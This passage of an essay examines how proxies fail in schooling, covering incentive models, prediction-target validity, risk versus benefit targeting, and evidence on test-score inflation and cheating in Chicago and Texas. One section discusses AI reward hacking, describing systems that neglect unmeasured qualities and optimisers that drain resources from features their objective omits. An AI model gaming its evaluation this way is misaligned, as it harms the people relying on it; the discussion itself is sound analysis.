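The teacher then chooses t₁ and t₂ to get the best balance of pay against the personal cost of effort. The authority wants the bonus rate, a, that produces the most total benefit once it has counted the teacher's effort and dislike of uncertain pay. With the symbols grouped for simplicity, the best rate is

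a = (B₁ − k·B₂) / (1 + r·v·c)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and k is the amount of effort on thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. In the denominator, r measures the teacher's dislike of risk, v is the variance of the noise in the test, and c is larger when effort responds less to pay.

Say an extra unit of basic skills is worth 10 and an extra unit of thinking is worth 12. If the two tasks didn't compete, k would be 0 and the numerator would be 10. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking, the numerator falls to 10 − 6 = 4. If it displaces 0.9 of a unit, the numerator is −0.8, and the formula gives a negative bonus, which would penalise high scores. Teachers could avoid the penalty by lowering scores, which takes no effort, so the authority does best to pay no bonus. The denominator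 only shrinks the rate further, because a noisier test makes pay less predictable and cautious teachers need compensation for that.

The conclusion is stronger when the teacher has a fixed amount of attention to divide freely between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to some limit and will do that much for a flat salary. Within that limit, a salaried teacher doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will divide them as the school wishes. Any bonus for basic skills, however small, leads the teacher to spend all the hours on them. If the job is worth nothing without the neglected task, a fixed wage is best even when the measure is perfectly accurate and the teacher doesn't mind risk.

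A supporter of test-based pay can dispute two of these assumptions. One is that the tasks compete. If teaching children to read fluently makes it easier to get them to discuss books, k is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be without the second task. The other is that teachers put in good effort without a bonus. In a school where some barely teach at all, a bonus may displace little unmeasured work. The theory doesn't settle whether either assumption holds in a particular school. The evidence in the 1991 paper came mostly from business, and included the finding that electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff where it's hard to measure what each person sells.

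Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work between teachers where the tasks can be separated. One could teach basic skills and be eligible for a bonus, while another could teach higher-order thinking on a flat salary. The second teacher would then have no measured task to shift effort towards. Schools may struggle to separate the tasks, since a good history lesson teaches reading and reasoning together.

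### When the optimiser is a program

A teacher's response to a bonus is limited by conscience, colleagues and willingness to do extra work, but a program has only the limits its developers built in. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. They model a system's behaviour as a mixture, with weight s on the evaluation and 1 − s on what its owners value. A quality that the evaluation leaves out keeps only 1 − s of its proper weight, so if s is a half, it counts for half of what it should. Measured qualities gain weight, though even one of these can lose weight if the evaluation gives it too little.

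Wang and Huang conclude that some neglect of unmeasured qualities is inevitable. Their proof assumes that total effort is fixed and that effort on one quality never improves another, which excludes cases where, for example, reading practice helps discussion. It also compares the system with an ideal, and a system that falls short of that ideal could still be much better than no system.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) reaches a stronger conclusion. Majka and El-Mhamdi count it among the early attempts to formalise Goodhart's law. In the paper's model, a person cares about many features of the world, all of which draw on shared resources, but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify conditions under which a machine that optimises indefinitely makes the person worse off without limit. It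 takes resources from the features left out because doing so doesn't lower its score on the objective.

A school timetable is a small example of this mechanism, though the damage is limited. Suppose a school splits 30 hours a week between tested subjects (T) and everything else (U), and the total value to pupils is √T + √U, so the first hours spent on either are worth more than later ones. A program sets the timetable to raise test results, which depend only on √T.

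| Tested hours | Other hours | Test results (√T) | Total value (√T + √U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 3.16 | 7.63 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.87 | 7.75 |
| 25 | 5 | 5.00 | 7.24 |
| 30 | 0 | 5.48 | 5.48 |

The first five hours help because the timetable started with too few hours of tested subjects. The next ten leave pupils worse off than at the start, and the last five do much more damage. Test results rise throughout the table, so someone who looked only at those results would not know when to stop adding hours.

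Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that results can be better if the person can revise the objective along the way or if the objective covers every feature. A school board can revise its objective by reviewing its targets every year. But no objective can cover every feature if, as Biesta argues, some purposes of schooling cannot be measured even in principle.

### Conditions under which a proxy holds up

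Proxies can still be useful. In the lesson example, a measure that was half noise gave 71 percent of the benefit of perfect knowledge, and in the timetable example, the first push to raise test results helped pupils. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about much larger risks, accepts that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make the real outcome worse. It argues that designers should test a proxy under the pressure it will face.

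*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a result called Goldilocks' law. No matter how little information about the true goal a designer can convey, some proxy improves on the present state of affairs if the optimiser is weak enough. The paper also proves that a sufficiently capable optimiser given the same limited information would cause a catastrophe.

Together, the models suggest that a school can rely on a proxy under certain conditions. The discrepancy between the proxy and the goal should be light-tailed and unrelated to the goal, or at least not largest where outcomes are worst. The options should lie within the range the records cover. If the school intends to raise the measure, and not just use it to choose, whatever raises the measure should also bring about the goal. The people being scored should not be able to change their scores with little effort. Measured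 work should benefit unmeasured work, or at least not compete with it for time.

A principal who uses a reading test to choose which 30 pupils get a tutor probably meets most of these conditions. The pupils gain nothing they want by failing, the scores are in their usual range, and no one's pay depends on the result. If the superintendent then ties the principal's bonus to the same test, the last two conditions may both fail, even though the test hasn't changed. Software can also select much more heavily than a committee does. If it ranks ten thousand lesson sequences by time spent, the top one may well be a sequence that a pupil left open on a forgotten tablet.

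Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful, and that recommenders make this worse by changing the behaviour they learn from. They are writing about powerful general-purpose AI under strong pressure, and conclude that developers need a firm limit on optimisation. A counsellor's telephone list is a very different case, but the difficulty of locating that point applies to schools too, since the board in the timetable example couldn't have found the best split from test results.

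Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist who studies how proxies fail, says in the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that a proxy is under constant pressure to drift from the goal, but other forces can keep the two aligned. A firm whose internal targets lead it to make unusable products will go out of business. Schools have a weaker check of this kind because years may pass before anyone learns how former pupils are doing.

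### Remedies and their limits

Manheim's paper, which he later published in a journal as *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), describes remedies designers can use. Three follow closely from the theory: using several measures, capping the reward and keeping part of the measurement unannounced.

Averaging several measures reduces noise. If the developer in the lesson example ran two pilots with independent noise and averaged them, the average G among the top 1 percent would rise from 1.88 to 2.18. Four pilots would raise it to 2.38, compared with 2.67 if the developer knew G exactly. These gains depend on the noise being independent. If half of the variance in the noise is common to every pilot, perhaps because they all used the same keen volunteers, no number of pilots can raise the average G above 2.18.

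Extra measures can also protect neglected work. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, then science, art and physical education have a weight of zero. Even a crude measure such as hours of art would give a school some reason to keep art. But a school can teach those hours badly, and someone still has to set the weights. Braganza describes a "proxy treadmill", in which every new measure exposes another neglected aim that needs a measure. His father, who worked in a hospital, saw the number of administrative staff grow relative to medical staff.

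Capping the reward limits the pressure directly. A school could earn its full bonus at a set score and nothing more above it. In the fixed-attention version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this works better than a small uncapped bonus, which still leads teachers to spend every hour on the test. Once a teacher has reached the cap, the remaining hours are free for other things. But people may relax when they reach the cap, and the cap can itself become a target, as when airlines responded to a legal maximum on crews' working hours by scheduling as close to it as they could. If the cap is a pass mark, it also rewards attention only to the pupils just below it. And the authority has to know roughly where to set the cap, which is about 15 hours in the timetable example.

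An authority can try to deter gaming by making a measure unpredictable. It might draw test topics at random, decide afterwards how much each part counts, or send an inspector without warning. Teachers who can't predict the measure have more reason to pursue the goal itself, provided they understand it. But secrecy becomes less effective over time, because schools learn the usual question types even when the questions are new each year. Feedback comes too late to guide anyone's work, and a reward that depends on a hidden rule can look arbitrary or corrupt. Secrecy is especially awkward for a public authority, because parents can't object to a target that nobody has published. It also doesn't reduce noise or fix a relationship between measure and goal that breaks down at extremes, since a secret measure can be just as inexact as a public one.

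An authority can avoid some of these drawbacks by publishing the measure it rewards and giving a sample of pupils a second test on the same material, with different questions and no consequences attached to the result. If scores rise on the rewarded test but stay flat on the second, the gain is probably specific to the rewarded test. The comparison doesn't show which of the four processes is responsible, and it can't detect losses in anything neither test covers.

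## Theory: how a prediction can answer the wrong question

A target can be wrong even when no one has a reason to game it. Imagining a model that never makes a mistake can reveal such faults. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recommend this thought experiment in *Ground(less) Truth*. Other researchers devised it for child-welfare scores and called it the Oracle Test. Suppose the invented district had an oracle that knew each September which ninth-graders would earn a diploma within four years. The board would still have to ask whether the diploma was the right label, whether the forecast depended on help that the district was about to withdraw, whether a call could help the pupils who were certain not to graduate on time, and what else the calls affected.

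### When the label measures something else

Guerdan and colleagues write Y* for the outcome people care about and Y for the record that stands in for it. Because Y* isn't in the data, developers must first assume some link between Y and Y* (the measurement step), then train a model to predict Y from a pupil's recorded characteristics, X (the prediction step). Many take the measurement step without noticing. Testing the model on held-out pupils checks only the prediction step.

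Suppose a district wants to predict which pupils will get into serious fights, and trains a model using suspensions as the label. In each of two schools, 8 percent of pupils fight. One school suspends a quarter of the pupils who fight and the other suspends three quarters, so the suspension rates are 2 and 6 percent. A model that knows which school a pupil attends will correctly predict a suspension rate three times as high at the stricter school. Anyone who reads its predictions as forecasts of fighting will wrongly conclude that pupils there are three times as likely to fight.

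*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) adapts the social sciences' checks on construct validity to prediction targets. A developer can apply most of these checks before building a model. The last column of the table below shows how they apply to the invented district.

| Check | What it requires | On-time diploma as a measure of doing well in life |
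|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The measure looks right at first sight | It does, which shows very little |
| Content validity | Experts agree that it covers the concept | Teachers may object that it leaves out health |
| Convergent validity | It correlates with another measure of the same concept | Compare it with a survey of former pupils |
| Discriminant validity | It can be told apart from related but different concepts | Check that it isn't mainly a measure of family income |
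| Predictive validity | It predicts a related outcome later on | Compare it with employment at twenty-five |

A second measure may share the first one's flaw, which weakens the convergent check. For example, diplomas and grades both depend on how strictly teachers mark, so a correlation between them proves little. Evidence from separate records is better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, developers trained a child-welfare score to predict whether a child would be removed from home. They then found that children with higher scores were also more likely to go to hospital later with an injury.

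Coston and colleagues group threats to validity into three kinds of mismatch. The target may differ from what people meant to predict, as with suspensions. The inputs may have no plausible link to the outcome. The people in the records may also differ from those the model will score, as when a district trains on year groups from before a change in its graduation rules. Some mismatch is unavoidable because the records always come from the past, so what matters is how large it is. Coston and colleagues suggest starting with what a school would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future. The district might ask whether a pupil will be able to support herself at thirty. It can then compare that outcome with what its records measure and look for pupils for whom the two are most likely to differ, such as those who leave early for a good apprenticeship.

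### A test for predicting the wrong thing

A dropout score will correlate somewhat with poverty, because poverty makes it harder to stay in school. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, uses a comparison instead of setting a limit on that correlation. A score should predict acceptable outcomes better than it predicts something nobody should use it to predict.

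The test needs each person's score and at least one acceptable yes-or-no outcome, such as graduation. It also needs a yes-or-no fact that would be unacceptable as a target, such as eligibility for free school meals. It doesn't need Y*. With several acceptable outcomes, the steps are:

1. Split the records at random and set one part aside for calibration.
2. For each outcome separately, use the calibration part to turn scores into probabilities. The same dropout score might correspond to an 85 percent chance of graduating and a 60 percent chance of receiving free meals.
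3. In the other part, calculate how far each probability was from the truth for each pupil. This error is the loss.
4. For each pupil, rank the outcomes from the smallest loss to the largest, then average the rank of the unacceptable one over all pupils.
5. Shuffle the losses among the outcomes within each pupil, recalculate the average, and repeat many times. The score passes if shuffling produces an average rank as high as the real one no more than 5 percent of the time.

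When only one outcome is acceptable, the analyst uses a paired comparison of losses instead of the ranking. If they test several models, they need a stricter threshold, because otherwise one may pass by luck.

A pass is evidence that the score predicts the acceptable outcomes better than it predicts the unacceptable fact. It doesn't show that the score predicts Y*, since the acceptable outcomes may themselves be poor proxies for Y*. If a score doesn't pass, it may predict the unacceptable fact at least as well as the acceptable outcomes, or the sample may be too small to tell, so Coston treats that result as inconclusive.

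Coston tried the test on a model that uses admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race. For 91 percent of students, it predicted race better than any of the three acceptable outcomes, although race was not one of its inputs. A version that Coston trained to hide race didn't pass either.

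The make-up of the data may explain part of this, because 93 percent of the students were white. After calibration, a score that contains no information would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of above-median grades. On Coston's measure of loss, the error for a white student would be −ln 0.93, or about 0.07, for race and −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, for grades. Race would therefore look better predicted than first-year grades for every white student, or 93 percent of the students. The version trained to hide race also didn't pass, even though its correlation with race was only 0.10, lower than with any of the acceptable outcomes. Coston's explanation is that calibration recovers information about race that is hidden in the raw predictions.

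The evidence is firmer for the original model. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades. This suggests that leaving a variable out of a model may not stop the score from tracking it. Montana's dropout model omits race and poverty, but its score could still track either of them through attendance, suspensions and changes of school.

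Coston also tested COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The test did not establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts a defendant's race or whether they are under 25. The result for race narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

Coston notes that the law-school analysis also does not account for the possibility that a student's grades and bar result depend on which law school admitted them. If they do, the labels partly reflect an earlier admissions decision.

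### Outcomes that past decisions shaped

Let Y be 1 if a pupil drops out and 0 if not, so that the average of Y is a dropout rate. Three averages are easy to confuse:

- E[Y | X] is the dropout rate among past pupils with characteristics X, given whatever help they received.
- E[Y(0) | X] is the rate if none of those pupils had received help.
- E[Y(1) | X] is the rate if all of them had.

Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X]. A district deciding who needs help wants E[Y(0) | X].

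Suppose that 50 percent of a district's pupils in foster care would drop out without a mentor, and 10 percent would with one. The district has been giving mentors to 80 percent of them, chosen at random, so their recorded dropout rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 percent. Another group of pupils, which has never had mentors, has a dropout rate of 25 percent. A model trained on these records ranks the second group as higher risk, which matches the recorded outcomes. If the district then moves all the mentors to that group, the dropout rate among foster pupils will rise from 18 to 50 percent.

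In the 1990s, doctors nearly made a mistake of this kind when deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes how one of the models built to help them learned from patient records that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Doctors had been treating asthmatic patients more aggressively, often sending them straight to intensive care, and many survived because of it. The deaths were counted correctly, but Tal argues that even perfect labels record what happened under the care patients actually got, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen if everyone got the same care.

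Which average outcome a school needs to predict depends on the decision. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish offering help from granting an opportunity. To offer tutoring, a school needs to predict how a pupil would do without it. For a place in advanced maths, it needs to predict how the pupil would do if admitted, but it has seen results in that class only for pupils it let in.

Old records can sometimes supply the missing average, because some past pupils went without help. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on prediction and intervention, list the usual conditions. Pupils of every kind must have had some chance of going without help, which rules out a district that gave a mentor to every foster pupil. The records must also include everything that influenced both who got help and who dropped out, and in schools they often don't. If counsellors chose whom to mentor after talking to the family,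 they may have passed over pupils who seemed to be coping. Those pupils' dropout rate would make going without a mentor look safer than it is. A randomised trial meets both conditions by design.

A model can also make its own forecast come true. Suppose it gives a pupil a low chance of doing well in maths, so the school puts her in the bottom set, where she never meets the harder material. Her results are poor, so the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a paper about medical models, concludes that people who monitor such tools should look mainly at how treatment and outcomes change, and less at predictive performance. A school that checked only whether last year's forecasts were correct would count this forecast as a success.

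### Risk and benefit

Even a correct estimate of E[Y(0) | X] doesn't show who would gain from help. Take two pupils:

| | Dropout risk without help | Dropout risk with help | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Pupil B | 40% | 15% | 25 points |

A risk score ranks A first, although help reduces B's risk of dropping out five times as much. A district with 100 pupils like A and 100 like B should expect 120 dropouts if it helps no one. If it can help only 100 pupils, helping those like A reduces the total to 115, while helping those like B reduces it to 95. A score could therefore predict dropout without error and still select the pupils for whom help prevents fewer dropouts.

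Ranking by risk uses E[Y(0) | X], and ranking by benefit uses E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. Y(1) is subtracted from Y(0) because dropping out is the bad outcome, so a positive difference means a benefit. Economists who study anti-poverty programmes call the first approach "targeting on deprivation" and the second "targeting on impact".

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, compared ways of choosing which students to remind, using trials with over 53,000 community-college students in New York. The City University of New York and the organisation ideas42 had texted and emailed randomly chosen students to remind them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who renewed by the June deadline from 37 to 43 percent. Athey and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the university had reminded only half the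 students, chosen in different ways.

Choosing students at random would have kept half of the total gain, and choosing those with the largest estimated effects would have kept about 68 percent. The best method, which started with students who had a middling chance of renewing, would have kept around 75 percent. Starting with the students least likely to renew, as a typical early warning list would, did very poorly.

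A reminder works best on someone who is already close to acting. If it multiplies every student's odds of renewing by 1.3, a 10 percent chance rises to about 13 percent, a 50 percent chance to about 57, and a 90 percent chance to about 92. A simple model built on this assumption beat a much more flexible one that estimated each student's benefit directly, because the direct estimates were noisy. Predictions of what students would do without a reminder were therefore useful, once a trial had shown which students responded.

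These results may not apply to every kind of help. A reminder is a very small intervention, and intensive tutoring might do the most for the students furthest behind. Meeting the deadline was also a proxy outcome, since the deadline wasn't binding and students who met it might still not finish a degree.

A school may still have good reasons to help A first. Liu and colleagues accept that serving the neediest can match people's sense of who deserves help, and they want institutions to say openly when that is their aim. To justify this on the figures above, the board would have to value preventing a dropout among pupils like A more than five times as highly as preventing one among pupils like B. It might do so if pupils like A have far worse prospects without a diploma, or if the district's schools had failed them earlier. The five-point effect could also mean that the help is too weak for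 the problem. In that case, A may need a tutor or stable housing, and taking A off the list would be a mistake.

However, the argument from need only works if the district ranks pupils by their risk of dropping out if left alone. A district that ranked them by E[Y | X] instead would pass over the foster pupils in the earlier example, half of whom would drop out if left alone.

### What the target leaves out

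Suppose a school's label is sound and its program accurately predicts how each pupil would do in advanced maths if admitted. Two pupils are competing for the last place, with predicted marks of 75 and 72. The first would have to give up orchestra, which she loves, and the second wants to be an engineer. A teacher might well choose the second pupil, but a program that ranks by predicted mark will rank the first higher. Coston and colleagues use the term "omitted payoff bias" for cases where a decision has several aims and the target covers only one. Testing the program against that one aim will overstate how well it serves the decision as a whole.

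Developers can easily overlook timing, because waiting usually makes predictions more accurate. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) analyses a planner who learns a little more about each person in every period while some people drop out. Suppose a pupil has a 20 percent chance of leaving in each of four years, and help would remove that risk. Help at the start prevents a departure with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. Help with one year left prevents a departure with probability 20 percent, and by then about half of such pupils have already left.

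Waiting can even make the ranking worse. The pupils at greatest risk are the easiest to identify from rough early data, and they tend to leave first. The remaining pupils are more alike, so they are harder to rank even though the school knows more about each of them. Shirali and colleagues find that this happens when risks differ widely between people. They assume that each person's risk stays the same from year to year, which is unlikely for teenagers. Still, their result gives the invented district a reason to prefer a rough list in ninth grade to a precise one in twelfth.

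### When several targets are reasonable

The examples so far have each had a better and a worse target, but often several targets are defensible. Navigate, a product that colleges use to find students at risk of dropping out, has predicted different outcomes at different colleges: staying enrolled until the next autumn, graduating within four years, or graduating at any time.

In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of target matters. They used a public, partly synthetic version of the hospital data behind a well-known audit of a health-cost score. They trained separate models to predict total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic illnesses. They also combined the predictions using every possible set of weights, and looked at who would qualify for extra care.

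For nearly 5 percent of patients, selection depended on the weights. Switching between models that predicted the same target almost equally well mattered much less, and could displace only about 1 to 2 percent of the patients selected. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a share of everyone in the sample and the second is a share of those selected. At the 5 percent rate, selection would depend on how the board weighted its aims for about 300 of the invented district's 6,000 ninth-graders.

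The choice of target also changed which groups benefited. Among the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest, the share who were Black differed by more than 10 percentage points between models. Yet the share of each kind of cost or illness that these patients accounted for differed by less than 5 points. An administrator who compared only the models' performance would have seen little reason to prefer one over another.

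With the top 10 percent selected, more than half of the patients chosen were the same whatever the weights. A school could first call the families who appear on every version of its list, then have the board discuss the rest. But agreement between versions is reassuring only if the targets don't share a fault. All three hospital targets, for example, could be affected by which patients had been able to see a doctor.

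### Whether anyone should decide this way

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that these problems are serious enough to reverse the burden of proof. Their argument covers any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. This includes a college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not one that uses a fixed test cut-off or trains a model to copy its admissions officers.

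They regard such systems as illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise. Besides mismatched targets and the gap between predicting an outcome and improving it, they object that training data rarely match the setting where the system is used, that accuracy differs between groups, and that people game the scores. They also argue that redesigning the systems won't remove these problems. A proper appeals process, for instance, uses up the staff time that the software was supposed to save.

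They also object that lives are hard to predict by any method. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) investigated why such predictions can be surprisingly inaccurate. They interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study and suggest that the causes may apply broadly.

Wang and colleagues looked for seven flaws in eight systems, including Navigate, and report concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in each system. They chose these eight from 47 candidates for their large consequences, so the result doesn't show how common the flaws are in tools with smaller consequences.

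Wang and colleagues summarise an opposing argument from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because carrying it doesn't affect the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues hold that many policy decisions are like this, and that authorities can make them well with machine learning and ordinary records. A school example might be choosing which pupils to test for dyslexia. The test doesn't change whether a pupil has dyslexia, so the school can use a good prediction to decide whom to test.

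Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across any real problem in which cause and effect can be ignored when choosing the best intervention. Even the dyslexia case depends on cause and effect to some degree, because a diagnosis is useful only if the support that follows helps. Guerdan and colleagues attribute the neglect of decision dependence to treating decisions about people as umbrella problems.

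Defenders of prediction can also point out that the alternatives have flaws. Eligibility rules tend to have vague aims and crude cut-offs, and officials seldom test whether they work. Human judgement is inconsistent and often biased, and a counsellor in the invented district who ignored the list would still be guessing which students are in trouble. Wang and colleagues concede much of this, but answer that officials could test their rules, and that simple formulas a person can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks.

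The umbrella argument doesn't apply to the district's telephone calls, since they are meant to change the outcome that the model predicts. The amount of proof the district needs should depend on how much a wrong score could harm a pupil. If a score keeps a pupil out of a course, the presumption against using it seems right. An extra call from a counsellor is much less serious, and the district could justify it with a trial. But tossing a coin to decide whether to call each of the 600 pupils on the list would show only whether calls help the pupils with the highest scores. To learn whether others would gain more, the district would also have to call some randomly chosen pupils with lower scores.

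## Observation over decades: test scores as targets

By the late 1980s many American states and districts were judging schools by their test scores. Researchers have studied the consequences ever since, so there is an unusually long record of what happens when people, rather than recommenders, optimise this school proxy. A test is high-stakes if its results affect jobs, school ratings or pupils' promotion to the next grade, and low-stakes if little or nothing depends on them.

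### Giving the old test again

Score inflation is a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in what pupils have learned. Researchers look for it by giving pupils a second, low-stakes test in the same subject.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that took part on condition of anonymity. The district reported grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and each tenth is a month of schooling. In 1986 the district's median school scored 4.25 in third-grade maths on a commercial test the study calls Test C. The next year the district switched to Test B, and the median fell to 3.7. By 1990 it had risen to 4.3, which looked like a recovery.

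That year the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below the 1986 figure. Against newer national norms, the median was 3.7, six months below the median on Test B. Five schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B.

Lower effort on a test that didn't count probably explains little of the gap. The researchers gave about 135 pupils a different version of Test B, also with nothing at stake, and their typical scores came within a month of the official ones. However, practice on the first version may have hidden some of the effect of lower effort.

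The reading results are less clear. The median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990, but Test B reading scores had barely risen since 1987, so there was little gain to inflate.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, calls the evidence that high stakes cause score inflation "less than abundant" and objects that the 1991 study names neither the district nor the tests. Withholding the names makes the result hard to check, but the researchers had to do it to get access. Another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared being identified.

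Daniel Koretz, who led the study, explained in Education Week (2008) why even a well-designed test can mislead. A test samples a subject in the way a poll samples voters. Suppose a maths curriculum has 100 topics, the test always draws on the same 40, and a class knows half of the material in every topic. The teacher then moves time from the untested topics to the tested ones, until pupils know 80 percent of the material in those 40 and 30 percent in the other 60. Without any cheating, the test score rises from 50 to 80 percent, but knowledge of the whole curriculum stays at 50 percent (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30).

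Kentucky built its tests around the state's own standards in the 1990s, and Koretz counts the results among the most serious cases of score inflation on record. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers there attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. Koretz said in an interview with NEA, a teachers' union, that studies often find gains three to six times as large as they should be.

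### Texas and the national test

In the 1990s Texas reported such large gains on its state test that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which had no such consequences.

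Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by only 0.13 to 0.15, roughly in line with the rest of the country. Fourth-grade maths scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP, well ahead of the nation, but by even more on the state test. The gap between Black and white pupils widened slightly on NAEP but narrowed on the state test, where it ended at about half the size of the NAEP gap.

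The two tests don't cover identical material, and the maths results come from overlapping but different periods. Some pupils also got nearly every question right on the state test, leaving them little room to improve. This ceiling could artificially narrow the gap between groups, but it can't explain the large state gains because it would have made them smaller.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. The state maths test correlated with another maths test at 0.46 across pupils, but at only 0.02 across school averages. The other tests followed the usual pattern and correlated more strongly with each other across school averages than across pupils. A correlation calculated from only 20 schools could easily be off by 0.4 in either direction, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from it. Still, a state that rates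 schools needs a test that can distinguish between them, and in this sample the state test ranked them differently from the other tests.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* covers an apparent conflict between two RAND teams. One found that Texas's state test exaggerated pupils' gains. The other praised the state's progress on NAEP, after comparing it with other states and adjusting for pupils' backgrounds. Both could be right, because Texas pupils may have learned more than similar pupils elsewhere, but less than their state test scores suggested.

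*High Stakes in Chicago*, the economist Brian Jacob's Education Next summary of his own research, describes a similar pattern. Scores on the district's high-stakes test rose sharply after 1996, but younger pupils made no comparable gain on a low-stakes state test.

Pressure to raise test scores has also coincided with real improvement. In Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, Koretz argues that test-based accountability failed on balance, but credits it with part of a substantial rise in younger pupils' maths scores on NAEP. He adds that the gains seem to fade by the end of high school, that they are much smaller on two other testing programmes, and that some of them came from taking time from other subjects. He was replying to Dan Goldhaber, whose *A Gloomy Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, also in Education Next, points to Washington, DC, where scores rose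 on NAEP as well as on district tests and the city judged teachers on more than test results. Koretz answers that one successful district doesn't change the national average. That is true, but a district deciding how to use scores may learn more from a well-run system than from the average.

### Altered answer sheets

Teachers can also raise scores by changing pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt combined two indicators to look for this in Chicago, using the answer to every question on more than 40,000 sets of class tests from 1993 to 2000.

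The first is an unusual jump in scores that doesn't last. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 by its average gain this year and by the same pupils' gain the year after, then calculated

SCORE = (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class that ranks at 0.98 one year and 0.05 the next gets 0.98² + (1 − 0.05)² = 1.86. A class with an excellent teacher might rank at 0.98 and then 0.60, because real learning mostly persists. It would get 0.98² + (1 − 0.60)² = 1.12.

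The second indicator comes from the pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance, for classes whose answers were unusually alike overall or on particular questions, and for pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

Either indicator can be high in an honest class. In the three quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, the two were almost unrelated. If they were unrelated in every class, only 0.25 percent of class tests would fall in the top 5 percent on both. More than 1 percent did, and Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating. They estimate that serious cheating occurred in 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year, based on several cut-offs and the four tests that each class took.

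In 2002 the district let the researchers check the method by retesting more than 100 classes under supervision a few weeks after the official exam. The table shows average gains since the previous spring, in the test's own units.

| Classes | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspected of cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
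| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | not retested | 16.9 | not retested |

On the retest, the classes suspected of cheating lost most of their unusual gains, while the classes with apparently good teachers kept nearly all of theirs. This is strong evidence because Jacob and Levitt had identified both groups beforehand.

The method misses a lot of cheating, however. When the researchers simulated cheating by changing three answers for a quarter of a class on real answer sheets, it caught only 4 percent of the cases. The true rate of cheating, at least in Chicago, was therefore probably higher than they estimated.

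Cheating also responded to incentives. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached the national average in reading, and it soon required pupils in some grades to pass the test before moving up. In classes one standard deviation below average, probation raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points, and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1 percent. Stronger classes, which were at little risk from either rule, showed no significant change. The threat from probation was fairly mild, since no elementary school on probation lost its staff in those years.

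### Pupils near the pass mark

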